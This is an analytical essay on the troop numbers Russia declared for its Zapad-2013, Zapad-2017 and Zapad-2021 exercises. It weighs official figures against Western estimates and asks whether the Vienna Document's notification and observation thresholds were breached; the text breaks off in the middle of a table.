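Gavrilov gave the statement on 8 September 2021, two days before the exercise. Russia had sent its formal notification on 30 July, 42 days before the exercise. Gavrilov described the 6,400 as "a parameter covered by the Vienna Document 2011". In the same statement, he told the other governments at the meeting that there would be up to 200,000 participants overall.

The American delegation responded that day. In the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *AOB Statement on Russian ZAPAD-21* (2021), it pointed to a "massive discrepancy" between the 7,500 troops in Russia's notification and the 200,000 on the ministry's website. It also quoted the ministry's explanation that at most 6,400 would take part in maneuvers under a single operational command, and asked how Russia interpreted that phrase and why Zapad-2021 as a whole was not a single exercise.

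The Americans argued that "exercise activity" is a broad term, apparently broader than the ministry's "maneuvers". This only partly helps their case. Even if everything in Zapad-2021 was one activity in the ordinary sense, Russia could still reply that several headquarters commanded it.

The United States also asked why Russia had not announced Zapad-2021 by November 2019, as the rule for exercises of more than 40,000 troops would have required. If more than 40,000 countable troops took part in a single exercise, inviting observers in 2021 would not have made up for the missed deadline.

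Russia answered on 13 October in the Delegation of the Russian Federation's *On the outcome of the “Zapad-2021” exercise in September 2021* (2021). It said that the notified figure of no more than 6,400 was the strength of the Russian units on Russian territory covered by the Vienna Document. It also said that the exercise had followed "a single scenario" and that Russian and foreign troops in the Russian phase had together not exceeded 9,000. Russia concluded that it did not have to invite observers and had complied in full.

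The reply doesn't use or define the term "single operational command". It also doesn't address the 40,000-troop rule or explain why the troops in Belarus should be left out of the count.

As many as 2,000 foreign troops took part. Adding them to the 6,400 Russians gives a total of up to 8,400, which is consistent with a ceiling of 9,000. The American figure of 7,500 might also include foreign troops, since the notification must state both the total and each country's share, but without the notification itself this is a guess.

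### What the 6,400 measured

Russian officials and news agencies described the figure of 6,400 in several ways. The Moscow Times (2021), like the American delegation, reported the ministry's figure as the number of troops under a single operational command. Interfax's *Zapad-2021 strategic exercise has strictly defensive nature* (2021) described it as the number of servicemen from units that fall under the Vienna Document. In a report by the state news agency TASS (2021), a Russian general applied it to "certain episodes of the exercise".

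Translation may account for some of the variation, but the three descriptions lead to different counts. If the figure covers all units of the relevant kinds, it is a total for every land range in Russia. If it covers troops under one command, other groups of up to 6,400 could have been training elsewhere under other commanders. If it covers one episode, other episodes could also have involved up to 6,400 troops each.

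Wilk and Żochowski took the 6,400 as a limit for each training ground. They multiplied it by 15 grounds and concluded that 96,000 soldiers and sailors might be present in the final phase. This is the most the ministry's wording could allow, because it assumes that every ground was full at the same time. It also conflicts with the Belarusian figure of 12,800 troops on all the ranges in Belarus combined. Wilk and Żochowski doubted the official limit itself, so their total is weak evidence of how many troops were there.

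The October reply removed much of this ambiguity. Russia gave a ceiling of 9,000 for all Russian and foreign troops in the Russian phase, a claim that covers its whole territory however it divided the commands. The claim is also easier to disprove, because it is false if more than 9,000 countable troops were in the field in European Russia at once.

### The 20,000 troops at Mulino

The main stage of the exercise took place on 13 September at Mulino, a training range in the Nizhny Novgorod region east of Moscow. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* cites General Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, as saying that 20,000 troops took part there that day. That is more than twice the ceiling Russia later gave for its whole territory. If all 20,000 counted under the Vienna Document as troops in one exercise, Russia had to invite observers.

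For the count at Mulino to stay below 13,000, more than 7,000 of the 20,000 troops would have to be exempt. Some foreign soldiers might be, because the rule concerns the forces of participating states, and India and Sri Lanka are not among them. But there were at most 2,000 foreign troops, and Russia included them in its ceiling. Air force personnel could account for more, though Russia reported only about 80 planes and helicopters for the whole exercise. Russia might also have divided the troops among several commands, but that is a strained explanation for forces training at the same range on the day of the main event.

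The Estonian service doesn't explain whom Gerasimov included in his figure of 20,000 soldiers at Mulino, and a general who wants to impress an audience may exaggerate the strength at one range as well as the total for the exercise. His figure is good evidence that Russia contradicted itself, but weaker evidence that 20,000 soldiers were there.

The Estonian account of Kaliningrad provides a second check on Russia's declared 6,400 troops. About 2,000 marines, who count as land forces under the footnotes, moved into the region with landing craft and combat equipment, along with 900 other troops. If all 2,900 were in the field at the same time as the rest, only 3,500 of the declared troops were left for Russia's other land ranges. Gavrilov's list of those ranges includes Mulino, Strugi Krasnye near Estonia, Kirillovsky in the Leningrad region and Pogonovo near Voronezh. These four could have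 shared 3,500 troops only if their land exercises were small.

Wilk and Żochowski also expected the entire 1st Guards Tank Army and at least one division of another army to take part. A full tank army has far more than 6,400 soldiers, but a formation can be listed as participating even if some of its units stay in their barracks. The list alone therefore does not show how many troops were in the field.

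### One scenario and several commands

Russia's admission of a single scenario doesn't settle the American question, because two armies can train against the same imaginary invasion under separate commands, just as allies in a real war may fight the same enemy under their own generals.

Russia's own description of Zapad-2021 makes the claim of separate exercises harder to sustain. Russia said the scenario reflected "the overall operational and tactical environment", which suggests that the parts were responding to a common situation. It also called the activity on its territory the "Russian phase" of Zapad-2021. In the Vienna Document, a phase is a part of one activity, such as the transfer of troops or their return home. However, the word comes from an OSCE translation of the Russian original, so it is weak evidence on its own.

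Belarus's version of the scenario also spans the border. According to Wilk and Żochowski, the Belarusian deputy defense minister described a union of two imaginary states, the Republic of Polesia and the Central Federation, under attack from a coalition that included the Polar Republic. Gavrilov described only the Russian side to the OSCE and named just the Polar Republic and the Central Federation. The shared names show that Russia and Belarus were training for the same imaginary war.

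The evidence for one command is strongest within Russia. Gavrilov confirmed that all nine Russian training grounds were in the Western Military District. In War on the Rocks, Kofman describes the second half of a typical Zapad as a test of whether that district's headquarters can command the forces in the theater. A headquarters with that role would be a single operational command under the American military's reading, which depends on the authority to assign missions. But Kofman was writing before the exercise, and no published orders show what the headquarters did.

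It is harder to show that a single command controlled the troops in both countries. Russia and Belarus have a joint regional grouping of forces, which since 2017 has consisted of the 1st Guards Tank Army and the entire Belarusian military, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor. But Kofman considers the wartime relationship between the Russian headquarters and the Belarusian General Staff unclear. Gavrilov said that the chiefs of both General Staffs directed the exercise, which could mean one joint command or two national ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Military Exercises* (2021) says that Russia "ostensibly" used different commands to avoid the reporting requirement, but gives no evidence about who issued the orders.

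### From 200,000 down to 6,400

The counting rules can exclude many people from the announced total of 200,000, but the size of some of these groups can be roughly bounded. Subtracting the 12,800 troops in Belarus leaves 187,200 participants. The Estonian service lists 65 warships and 250 aircraft, far more than the 15 ships and 80 aircraft that Russia reported. At 300 sailors per ship and 50 people per aircraft, both generous assumptions, the crews total 32,000, which leaves about 155,000 participants.

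To stay below the observation threshold on its own territory, Russia would have to exclude more than 142,000 troops. Some might be excluded because of their location, since Eurasia Daily Monitor reports that the announced total covered drills as far away as Vladivostok, Kamchatka and the Kuril Islands, all outside the zone of application. But Gavrilov's list of Russian participants consists of the Western Military District, part of the Central Military District, airborne troops, long-range and transport aviation, and the Baltic Fleet. It includes neither the Eastern Military District nor the Pacific Fleet. If that list describes the 200,000 troops, those in the Far East can't account for much of the 142,000.

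Timing could explain more of the gap between the total and the September peak. Wilk and Żochowski date the active preparations to June and describe August exercises for engineers, military police, logistics units and troops trained against chemical weapons. A soldier who spent a week at one of these and then went home could count toward the total but not the September peak. So could staff officers who took part from their permanent headquarters.

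The rules could thus explain most of the gap, but Russia gave the OSCE no breakdown to confirm it. The 6,400 figure is right only if a very large share of the 200,000 troops was excluded. The critics would be right if just 6.5 percent of the 200,000 were countable troops in the field at the same time and under one command, because the exercise would then have required observers. At a little over 20 percent, it would also have broken the 40,000-troop rule.

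### Doubts about the 200,000

That calculation is useful only if the 200,000 is a real count. Kofman calls it inflated and can't tell whether the ministry invented it or counted everyone with some connection to the exercise over several months. The total might include reservists, civil defense workers and National Guard members preparing to suppress saboteurs. The ministry has announced inflated totals for other exercises. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers thought the figure was probably too high, but that Zapad-2021 was larger than earlier Zapads.

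The equipment figures support these doubts. The official numbers work out to about 90 troops per tank in Belarus, but almost 700 for the exercise as a whole. At the Belarusian ratio, 290 tanks would suggest a force of about 27,000. The comparison is rough, because an exercise for logistics or communications units needs few tanks.

Unlike the doubters, Wilk and Żochowski believe that 200,000 reflects the true scale of recent Russian strategic exercises. They take the small amount of heavy equipment as a sign that specialized units made up much of the force, and from this they infer that Zapad-2021 represented an operation at least twice as large. But a low equipment count is at least as consistent with an inflated personnel figure, and they offer no separate count to favor their explanation. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service also uses 200,000 but does not say whether it reached that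 number independently.

Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Kofman suggests that its military leaders want Western media to repeat large numbers because this makes the exercise look successful. *ZAPAD 2021 Communication Analysis*, published by the NATO StratCom COE, a research center on strategic communication, identifies a message aimed mostly at Russians that their country's military power had thoroughly intimidated NATO. A figure of 200,000 supports that message much better than 6,400 does.

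If Kofman is right about both the Russian and the Belarusian numbers, the two governments overstated the exercise to the public and understated it to the OSCE. Kofman calls the result "Europe's largest 'small' exercise". In that case, the gap between 200,000 and 6,400 would not show how many troops Russia hid, because part of it would come from people who did not take part.

In October, after the United States had asked about the discrepancy, Russia repeated the figure of around 200,000 to the OSCE rather than admit that it was mostly for show. In the same briefing, it said that fewer than 9,000 troops had taken part in the Russian phase.

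## How outsiders estimated the numbers: Zapad-2013 and Zapad-2017

The official troop numbers were 11,920 for Zapad-2013 and 12,700 for Zapad-2017. Foreign officials and analysts gave much higher numbers, from about 40,000 to 240,000, whereas in 2021 the largest number came from Russia itself. Few of the outsiders explained how they reached their totals. Those who did mostly added up units, railway traffic or simultaneous exercises, and each method tends to produce a different kind of error.

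### Adding up units

Analysts usually draw up an order of battle, a list of the units taking part, and add up the units' strengths. They find the units in press releases, interviews with commanders and local news, so they depend heavily on the Russian defense ministry. Norberg and Simpson call the ministry's exercise data "often vague, sometimes inconsistent" and nearly impossible to check against independent sources.

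The most common mistake is to count a whole unit when only part of it went into the field. Igor Sutyagin's forecast of 65,000 to 70,000 troops for Zapad-2017, published by RUSI, is an example. About 41,000 would come from formations that Russia had not declared: 19,000 to 20,000 paratroopers, 11,700 soldiers and marines of the Baltic Fleet, and 9,800 troops from two brigades in the far north. He had some grounds for this, since the commander of the airborne troops had said that three divisions would take part, and the commander of the Baltic Fleet had said that all its forces eventually would.

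After the exercise, RUSI published Sutyagin's list of the units he had identified, *Formations and Units involved in 'Zapad-2017' Russian-Belarussian strategic exercises*. Its entries for those same formations add up to only about 6,000 troops. A division can be said to take part if it sends one battalion, so the commanders had not necessarily lied. Jörgen Elfving and Peter Mattsson, who studied Zapad-2013 in a chapter of Zdanavičius and Czekaj (2015), *Russia's Zapad 2013 Military Exercise*, think that most of the Russian units they identified sent only part of their strength. Two Belarusian brigades on their list sent 200 soldiers each.

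Estimates based on equipment can be wrong in the same way. Russia had reported 110 tanks, 200 armored vehicles and 50 guns for its own part of Zapad-2017. In an earlier commentary for RUSI, Sutyagin matched this equipment to a tank regiment, an infantry regiment and a reconnaissance battalion. At full strength, these units have about 4,700 soldiers, but Russia had declared only 2,500. The difference would have raised the combined total for Russia and Belarus to 14,900, and he considered the evidence conclusive. But according to his later list, each regiment sent only one battalion, for a total of 1,080 soldiers instead of 4,475. Other units more than made up the difference, so he was probably right that Russia had understated the number, even though his first calculation was wrong.

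### Counting trains

Russian armored units travel long distances by rail, so the number of wagons limits how many can move. For 2017 the Russian defense ministry requested 4,162 wagons for transport to Belarus, compared with 125 in 2015 and 50 in 2016. Sutyagin calculated that a tank brigade of 2,900 soldiers needs 734 wagons, and that the 4th Guards Tank Division, with 9,600 soldiers, needs 2,180. He expected both to go to Belarus, and thought the remaining wagons could carry another 1,500 to 5,000 troops. In all, that would have put 14,000 to 17,500 Russian soldiers in Belarus.

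Near the end of the exercise, Belarus reported about 3,100 soldiers. Sutyagin used that number in his final count and found only parts of the 4th Guards Tank Division there. At his own ratio of about four soldiers per wagon, 3,100 soldiers need fewer than 800 wagons. Eurasia Daily Monitor suggests that a test of the army's supply system partly explains the large order. Wagons also carry fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and the army's order doesn't show how much the railway actually carried.

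The same caution applies to 2013. Järvenpää (2014), a Finnish account in *Zapad-2013*, reports that 25 troop trains and dozens of flights carried the participants up to 1,500 kilometers. Elfving and Mattsson write that the return of one army's units alone would have required 20 trains. These numbers show a large movement, but they cannot support a total of 70,000, which would have required each of the 25 trains to carry 2,800 people. Most participants in an exercise of that size must have traveled by road or trained near their bases, so a count of trains would miss them.

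### Satellites and radar aircraft

NATO countries watched Zapad-2017 with satellites and with aircraft whose radar can reach into western Russia, according to the BBC's *Zapad*. These systems are good at finding tanks, trucks and camps. To estimate troop numbers from vehicles, an analyst again has to assume how many people belong to each one. Images also do not show which headquarters gives the orders. NATO warns that the Russian military practices deception in its exercises and may hide or disguise part of a force.

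Belarus said that the last Russian troops left on 28 September 2017. Even with all this equipment, NATO still didn't know officially a week later whether they had gone, as Keir Giles (2018) notes in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets With Zapad-2017*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. General Ben Hodges, who commanded the US Army in Europe and presumably saw more intelligence than any outside analyst, was just as tentative about the number of troops. "My guess is that there probably were over 40,000", he told reporters, according to AFP's *40,000 troops in Russian war games* (2017).

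### Later admissions

Russian officials have sometimes given a much higher number after an exercise, which analysts then treat as the true one. When the official number for Kavkaz-2016 rose from 12,500 to 120,000, General Gerasimov explained that the 12,500 were only the soldiers who had fired live ammunition at designated ranges, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic War Game Zapad 2017 Has Begun* (2017).

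If that explanation is correct, the 12,500 figure left out troops it should have included, because land troops in the field count whether or not they fire a shot. The higher number is also uncertain, because Sutyagin says Russia admitted to 222,000 for the same exercise and doesn't explain the extra 102,000.

### Adding up everything that moved

An analyst who distrusts the boundaries Russia draws between exercises can instead add up all its military activity at the time. The National Interest's *The Other Russian Military Exercises of Fall 2017* reports that the Russian ministry announced at least 261 exercises in September 2017, or 324 including the National Guard's. Many ran at the same time as Zapad and followed the same scenario, and together they bring the total to around 40,000 participants.

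Giles objects that this method treats unrelated activities as one exercise. He writes that nobody outside the planning committee can be sure which exercises across Russia belong to Zapad, and that it is tempting to include them all. The same method would make many small, unconnected NATO exercises look like a single huge one. Elfving and Mattsson mention that Russia and Poland jointly practiced responding to an aircraft hijacking during Zapad-2013. Counting all concurrent activity would therefore include troops from Poland, a NATO member, in an exercise that many Poles regarded as a rehearsal for attacking them.

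Counting only what Russia calls Zapad is no better, because Russia can then set the total by choosing what to call Zapad. The American analyst Michael Kofman thinks that the General Staff blurs the boundaries on purpose. In an article for the European Leadership Network, he describes missile tests, readiness checks and other drills before, during and after Zapad-2017, which make it hard to see where the exercise ends. Analysts therefore need evidence that each drill was part of Zapad. Elfving and Mattsson had some for 2013, when two sources inside a brigade near St. Petersburg said that its training was part of the exercise.

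### Zapad-2013: the official numbers

Sources disagree on the official numbers for Zapad-2013. NATO, like Norberg and Simpson, gives 11,920 troops. Järvenpää, a former head of defense policy at the Finnish defense ministry, reports that Russia notified the OSCE of 12,900 troops in Belarus and 9,400 in Kaliningrad.

Elfving and Mattsson's breakdown probably explains the difference. They give 2,520 Russians in Belarus and 9,400 on Russian territory, which add up to NATO's figure of 11,920. NATO's figure therefore seems to leave out about 10,400 Belarusians. If so, the official total for both countries was about 22,300, above the observation threshold of 13,000, and Russia stayed below it only by reporting Belarus and Kaliningrad separately.

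The figure for Belarus was 12,900 troops, 100 short of the 13,000 threshold. Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan sent another 300 to 600, some of them to Cooperation-2013, a nominally separate exercise held in Belarus during the same week. If these troops were part of Zapad-2013, the total in Belarus alone exceeded the threshold.

### How 22,300 became 90,000

The estimate of 70,000 appeared within days of Zapad-2013. Blank (2013), in *What Do the Zapad 2013 Exercises Reveal?*, attributed it to unofficial Western estimates given off the record, and gave no breakdown. Järvenpää supplied one the following year, based on interviews with military intelligence officials from several countries who also did not want to be named.

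| Group in Järvenpää's account | Number |
|---|---|
| Troops in Belarus, as notified | 12,900 |
| Troops in Kaliningrad, as notified | 9,400 |
| Navy, air force and air defense | 6,000–9,000 |
| Staffs, logistics units and railroad troops | 18,000–20,000 |
| Interior ministry and civil defense troops | about 20,000 |
| **Total** | **66,300–71,300** |
| Separate interior ministry mobilization exercise | up to 25,000 |
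| **Total with the mobilization exercise** | **up to 96,300** |

Järvenpää's own total is "over 70,000", which requires using nearly the highest number in every row. He adds that some sources get more than 90,000 by including the mobilization exercise. NATO lists 90,000 for Zapad-2013 without saying where the number comes from, but the match suggests it was calculated the same way. If so, about half of NATO's 90,000 were interior ministry and civil defense personnel, who may not count under the Vienna Document.

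The last two groups may also overlap. Elfving and Mattsson describe a single interior ministry exercise that began on 17 September and involved 20,000 people and a call-up of reservists. Järvenpää lists about 20,000 interior and civil defense troops and a separate mobilization of up to 25,000. If his informants were describing the same exercise, the estimate of 90,000 counts many of these people twice.

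Järvenpää's and Blank's informants are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the two accounts are independent or come from the same few officials. Readers can roughly check the parts that others reported publicly. Elfving and Mattsson's sources give about 22,000 troops in Belarus and Kaliningrad, 20,000 from the interior ministry, 2,500 with the Northern Fleet, 1,500 with the strategic missile forces and 1,200 at two ranges near the Baltic states and Finland. That comes to about 47,000. Karlis Neretnieks, a retired Swedish major general, reaches a similar total with 45,000 troops, including 20,000 interior troops, plus 2,500 sailors.

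Most of the gap between 47,000 and 70,000 comes from the 18,000 to 20,000 staff, logistics and railroad personnel counted only in the anonymous account. If they were in the field, adding them to the 22,300 notified troops would give a total just over 40,000, enough for the limits on very large exercises to apply. But many of them may have worked from their permanent bases, and nobody has published evidence of where they were.

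Later writers dropped the distinctions between ground troops and other personnel, and between Russians and Belarusians. *NATO skeptical of Russian Zapad exercise* (Schultz, 2017) cites reports of "at least 75,000 boots on the ground", although the estimates included sailors and air crews. Business Insider's *Here's what we know about the reported 100,000 Russian troops* refers to 70,000 Russians, but Järvenpää's total includes more than 10,000 Belarusians.

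The best evidence against Russia's declaration for 2013 is therefore the 22,300 figure rather than the 70,000, together with any proof that the maneuvers in Belarus and Kaliningrad were one exercise. There is some evidence that they were. A Belarusian battalion traveled by train to the Gulf of Finland, sailed from there to Kaliningrad and landed on the coast alongside Russian marines, so at least one unit connected the two areas. Järvenpää also writes that all forces in the exercise came under the headquarters of Russia's 6th Army, near St. Petersburg. If that is true, they had a single operational command, and Russia and Belarus had to invite observers by their own numbers.

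However, the claim comes from the same anonymous interviews. Elfving and Mattsson place the operational headquarters at a training area in Belarus and think the commander of a different army, the 20th, most likely ran it. They couldn't tell whether this headquarters commanded the troops or only directed the exercise. The case depends on who was in command, and two careful studies disagree about that.

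### The forecasts of 100,000 and 240,000

For Zapad-2017, the estimates came before the exercise. According to Giles, senior figures including the German defense minister, Ursula von der Leyen, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, spoke of 100,000 troops. AFP reported that Estonia and Lithuania expected about the same number, although Sutyagin attributes a forecast of 140,000 to Lithuania. Ukraine's defense ministry expected 230,000 to 240,000 participants, according to The Globe Post (2017). Giles traces the 240,000 figure to an August statement by Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council.

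Giles could find no visible evidence for the estimate of 100,000 troops. He writes that it remained in use even as it became clear after the exercise that the real number was much smaller, though he also describes Russia's misreporting of troop numbers as an established way of evading the Vienna Document. NATO leaders may have had evidence in intelligence that they could not publish, but they produced none afterwards, and NATO's own later estimate was 60,000 to 70,000.

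Kofman told the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* that people had started from the estimates of 70,000 to 75,000 troops for Zapad-2013, added interior troops in cities across Russia to reach about 90,000, and rounded up. Eurasia Daily Monitor suggests that von der Leyen's briefings mentioned 100,000 as the upper limit and that she left out the more cautious estimates. Both explanations are guesses about other people's reasoning, but they fit together well, because an analyst who wanted an upper limit for 2017 would naturally have started with the highest estimate for 2013.

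According to Kofman, a number that included police-like troops all over Russia came to be treated as a prediction of how many soldiers would be at NATO's border. Giles expected the mistake to last. He quotes a September 2017 magazine article that stated as fact that the exercise had involved sending 100,000 troops "to Belarus and the Baltic".

Ukraine's number is harder to explain, because the reports do not specify which forces it covered. Giles calls it unsubstantiated and thinks such claims only made Ukraine less credible. Estimates made before the exercise varied partly because people used different definitions. Dmitry Gorenburg, an American specialist on the Russian military, told Business Insider that people disagreed about whether to count security agents and civilian officials. Counting them could raise an estimate from 70,000 to 100,000, but only a very broad definition would bring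 it to 240,000.

Some forecasts were more cautious. Kofman told The Globe Post that 65,000 to 70,000 troops were likely in the immediate region, and that a broader count could exceed 100,000. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* (2017), published the day before the exercise, described Western media estimates as too high. Afterwards Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) concluded that Russia had proved the commentators wrong by keeping the exercise small.

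The high forecasts made it easy for Russia to dismiss Western concerns. Before the exercise, its ambassador to NATO, Aleksander Grushko, had called talk of 100,000 troops speculation. Once the exercise turned out smaller, according to NATO, Moscow presented this as proof that Western concerns had been wildly exaggerated. The argument is poor, since a total far below 100,000 can still be far above 12,700.

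### What analysts counted afterwards

The estimates made after Zapad-2017 are much closer together.

| Estimate | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hodges, in AFP | over 40,000 | A "whole-of-government exercise" |
| Kofman, for the European Leadership Network | about 45,000 | Russians and Belarusians, perhaps half of them in the Baltic and Arctic region |
| Sutyagin, for RUSI | about 48,000 | Units from Kaliningrad to Sakhalin, 23,000 of them in the declared areas |
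| NATO | 60,000–70,000 | About 12,000 in Belarus and the rest in Russia |

In December 2017, NATO published its figure of 60,000 to 70,000 and credited it to unnamed "foreign analysts". By then Sutyagin and Kofman had both lowered their estimates. The figure is close to what each of them had predicted before the exercise, so NATO may have reported a forecast as a result. Or it may have taken Sutyagin's 48,000 as the number in Russia alone and added 12,000 for Belarus, which gives the lower end of its range.

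The estimates by Hodges, Kofman and Sutyagin are similar but cover different people, so their agreement is less reassuring. The entries with troop figures on Sutyagin's list add up to about 42,000 on Russian soil. The 3,100 Russians in Belarus bring the total to 45,100, and a few thousand more for the entries without figures would bring it to 48,000. Adding the Belarusians would push the total above 52,000 even before those entries are counted. His 48,000 therefore probably covers only Russians, as Giles reads it, whereas Kofman's 45,000 includes about 7,000 Belarusians.

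Sutyagin's total of 42,000 is also an example of the broadest kind of count. Its largest entry is for artillery units in four Russian provinces outside the declared area, "up to 10,000 men" according to the Russian ministry. About 4,800 were ships' crews, and 3,800 were near the Pacific, outside the zone of application. After the exercise, he found far fewer soldiers in each formation than he had predicted but added many more places to his count, so his total fell by only about 30 percent.

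### Sutyagin's count at the declared ranges

For the Vienna Document, it is more useful to count only the troops at the places Russia had declared. Russia had declared about 2,500 troops in all at three training ranges on its own soil: Luzhskiy, south of St. Petersburg; Strugi Krasnye, near Estonia; and Pravdinskiy, in Kaliningrad. This count avoids Giles's objection, because nobody disputes that these ranges were part of Zapad.

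Sutyagin gives troop numbers for 14 units at Luzhskiy, which add up to 4,490. The largest are a reinforced battalion of 1,000 from an infantry brigade, a supply brigade of 750, a tank battalion group of 550, an infantry battalion of 530 and a paratrooper group of 450. An army headquarters and its communications brigade add another 500. The other seven units are small, mostly artillery, missile and engineer detachments, and have 710 soldiers in total.

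| Area | Declared | Sutyagin's itemized count |
|---|---|---|
| Luzhskiy | – | 4,490 |
| Strugi Krasnye | – | 1,650 |
| Pravdinskiy | – | 1,000 |
| **Three ranges in Russia** | **2,500** | **7,140** |
| Belarus | 10,200 | 10,175 (Belarus's own report) |
| **Both countries** | **12,700** | **17,315** |

If these numbers are roughly right, Russia understated the number of its own troops by almost two thirds. Most of the numbers are Sutyagin's estimates of the strength of a battalion or company, not counts of soldiers, and his forecasts show that such estimates can be badly wrong. This time, though, he included only the parts of units that he believed had participated, rather than assuming that whole regiments had.

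The Russian part is still below the notification threshold of 9,000 troops. It could be higher, because Sutyagin gives no number for the elements of one division at Luzhskiy, but they would have had to add 1,860 soldiers to reach the threshold. He also lists about 2,100 troops at two undeclared ranges nearby, Kamenka near St. Petersburg and Khmelevka in Kaliningrad. Including them brings the Russian part to 9,240, enough to require notification but not observers.

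The combined total for the two countries, however, was about 17,300 troops, above the observation threshold of 13,000. Some of the troops in Belarus belonged to air force and air defense units, which the rule does not count, but more than 4,300 people would have to be exempt to bring the total below the threshold.

With 10,175 troops in Belarus, another 2,825 in Russia would bring the total to the threshold of 13,000. The paratroopers at Strugi Krasnye, the infantry brigade's battalion and the tank battalion group at Luzhskiy come to 3,200. Sutyagin could therefore be wrong about everything else in Russia and the total would still exceed the threshold, as long as nearly all the troops reported in Belarus count.

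He puts the total for the declared areas at around 23,000, which is higher than the itemized figure, but he does not itemize the rest or say whether the total includes Belarusians. If it does, about 12,800 troops were on the Russian side, just too few to require observers on their own. If it covers only Russians, subtracting the 3,100 in Belarus leaves almost 20,000, and Russia had to invite observers even if its part was a separate exercise. Kofman's estimate of perhaps half of 45,000 in the Baltic and Arctic region is similar to the 23,000, but it covers a wider area and both nationalities, so it doesn't show whether the 23,000 includes Belarusians.

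### One exercise or two

On the itemized numbers, Russia and Belarus had to invite observers only if the troops in the two countries belonged to the same exercise. The official announcement is evidence that they did, because the Russian ministry gave one total, 12,700, for a single exercise across both countries. Keeping that total below 13,000 would have served no purpose under the Vienna Document if the two parts were separate, since each was already below the threshold. Yet Russia also declined to announce the exercise on the grounds that few troops would be on its own territory, which makes sense only if each country counts separately. Grushko assured reporters, in Schultz's paraphrase, that none of the planned Zapad drills would involve more than 13,000 troops, which is consistent with either reading.

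Sutyagin's list gives the locations of headquarters but not which troops each one commanded, so it doesn't establish whether a headquarters in Belarus was commanding troops in Russia. The headquarters of the 1st Guards Tank Army was at a range in Belarus, while battalions from one of its divisions were training at Luzhskiy in Russia. If the headquarters was commanding all its units, its authority extended across the border. But the headquarters of the 6th Army was also at Luzhskiy and may have commanded the troops there, including the tank army's battalions.

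Hodges had no doubt that the separate drills "were all connected" from a professional military standpoint, but the Vienna Document requires more than a connection. Giles suggests in a note that Russia may itself have supplied what was missing, because it is proud that its new National Defense Control Center in Moscow can exercise operational command centrally. Strictly speaking, he argues, this should make all future Russian exercises subject to the rules on observation. That would include Zapad-2017. But without evidence that the center actually assigned missions in both countries, the argument comes close to the mistake he warns against, because it would treat all exercises in Russia as one.

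## Whether the declarations broke the rules

The Western case against Russia consists of five claims: that the events Russia and Belarus reported separately were one activity, that this activity reached a threshold, that Russia knew this, that Russia divided the activity or understated its size to keep observers away, and that Russia therefore broke its commitment under the Vienna Document.

A state must invite observers once a single exercise reaches the observation threshold, whatever it intended, so failing to invite them because of an honest miscount would still be a breach. The more serious accusation of evasion does depend on what the state knew and why it acted. A state can also evade the rule without breaching it, if it really does put its troops under unconnected commanders.

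Critics also tend to combine two accusations, underreporting and splitting, that need different proof. The Congressional Research Service, for example, writes that Russia routinely avoids the requirements by claiming a number below the limit or by holding several smaller exercises instead of a large one. A state willing to report a false number has little need to split its exercises.

### One activity or several

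NATO makes the broadest claim about Zapad-2017. Its spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, said that "all these activities together constituted a single strategic exercise", referring to what Russian forces did across the whole country that week. NATO lists a simulated missile attack by a Northern Fleet submarine on the third day, a missile strike by the fleet's ships on the sixth, the defense of Moscow against cruise missiles, and railway troops repairing track that enemy missiles had supposedly destroyed. It also points out that although the official scenario was a fight against terrorists, defeating them took three days of operations by armored forces with heavy air support. These activities could all plausibly be part of the same war scenario.

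Under the Vienna Document, however, the test is who commanded the land troops. Most of the events on NATO's list involved ships, missiles or air defenses, which do not count toward the troop total, and NATO accepts that some of the missile launches may have been routine tests of aging weapons. Giles's warning against merging everything that happens at the same time applies here too.

NATO's complaint about the Northern Fleet's separate district can help Russia's case. Each military district is also a joint strategic command. If the fleet's command assigned missions to the troops in the far north, those troops were in a separate exercise under the Vienna Document, however convenient that boundary was for Moscow. NATO has a better argument when it describes the yearly exercises as a test of whether the General Staff can direct strategic operations. A General Staff that assigned missions in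 several districts would be a single operational command in the American sense. But NATO is describing the purpose of the exercises, and it cites no orders showing that the General Staff assigned the missions.

After Zapad-2017, Oleg Salyukov, the commander of Russia's land forces, came close to conceding the point when he told TASS that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise" and that it had really extended over many ranges. He evidently considered the undisplayed parts to be part of the same exercise. But he gave no troop number and named no headquarters, and "displayed" may refer to what Russia showed its guests and the press rather than to what it declared.

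Russia gave a single total for both countries in 2017 and admitted to a single scenario in 2021. These facts are better evidence that the activity on both sides of the border was one exercise, though neither shows that the forces had a common commander.

### Whether the activity reached a threshold

The Helsinki Commission (2018), a US government body that monitors the OSCE agreements, reports that Western officials publicly voiced suspicions of manipulation when the official total for Zapad-2017 was just below the threshold. On 23 September 2017, three days after the exercise ended, The Washington Post quoted NATO's supreme commander in Europe as saying that it was "larger than what they told us". He presumably had access to good intelligence, but the quoted remark contains no number.

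The most useful troop counts are lower than the famous ones. Sutyagin counted about 17,300 troops for 2017, and the Russian and Belarusian governments' own figures give 19,200 for 2021. Both numbers are evidence of a breach only if the troops in Russia and Belarus were in the same exercise.

A breach is hard to establish from a public troop total, as an example from the U.S. State Department (2019) shows. In September 2018, Russia's Southern Military District announced 30 battalion exercises at 15 ranges, involving more than 45,000 personnel between mid-September and the end of October. That total is more than three times the observation threshold of 13,000, but it averages only about 1,500 people per exercise. If all 15 ranges had held an exercise of that size at the same time, about 22,500 people would have been training at once. Russia would have had to invite observers if at least 13,000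 of them counted toward the threshold and served under one command in a single activity. If each range had its own independent commander, none of the exercises came near even the lower notification threshold.

American officials could not tell which of these was true, or whether 45,000 was a peak or a cumulative total. They added that public totals can include people whom the Vienna Document does not count, such as internal security forces, air defense crews and strategic missile troops.

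The Zapad totals are better evidence than the 45,000 figure because most of them cover one named exercise lasting about a week, but they leave the same uncertainty about command.

### The numbers just below 13,000

NATO's table of Russia's yearly strategic exercises is the main evidence that the low numbers were deliberate. Arranged by region, it looks like this.

| Region | Exercise | Announced by Russia | NATO's estimate |
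|---|---|---|---|
| West | Zapad-2009 | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| West | Zapad-2013 | 11,920 | 90,000 |
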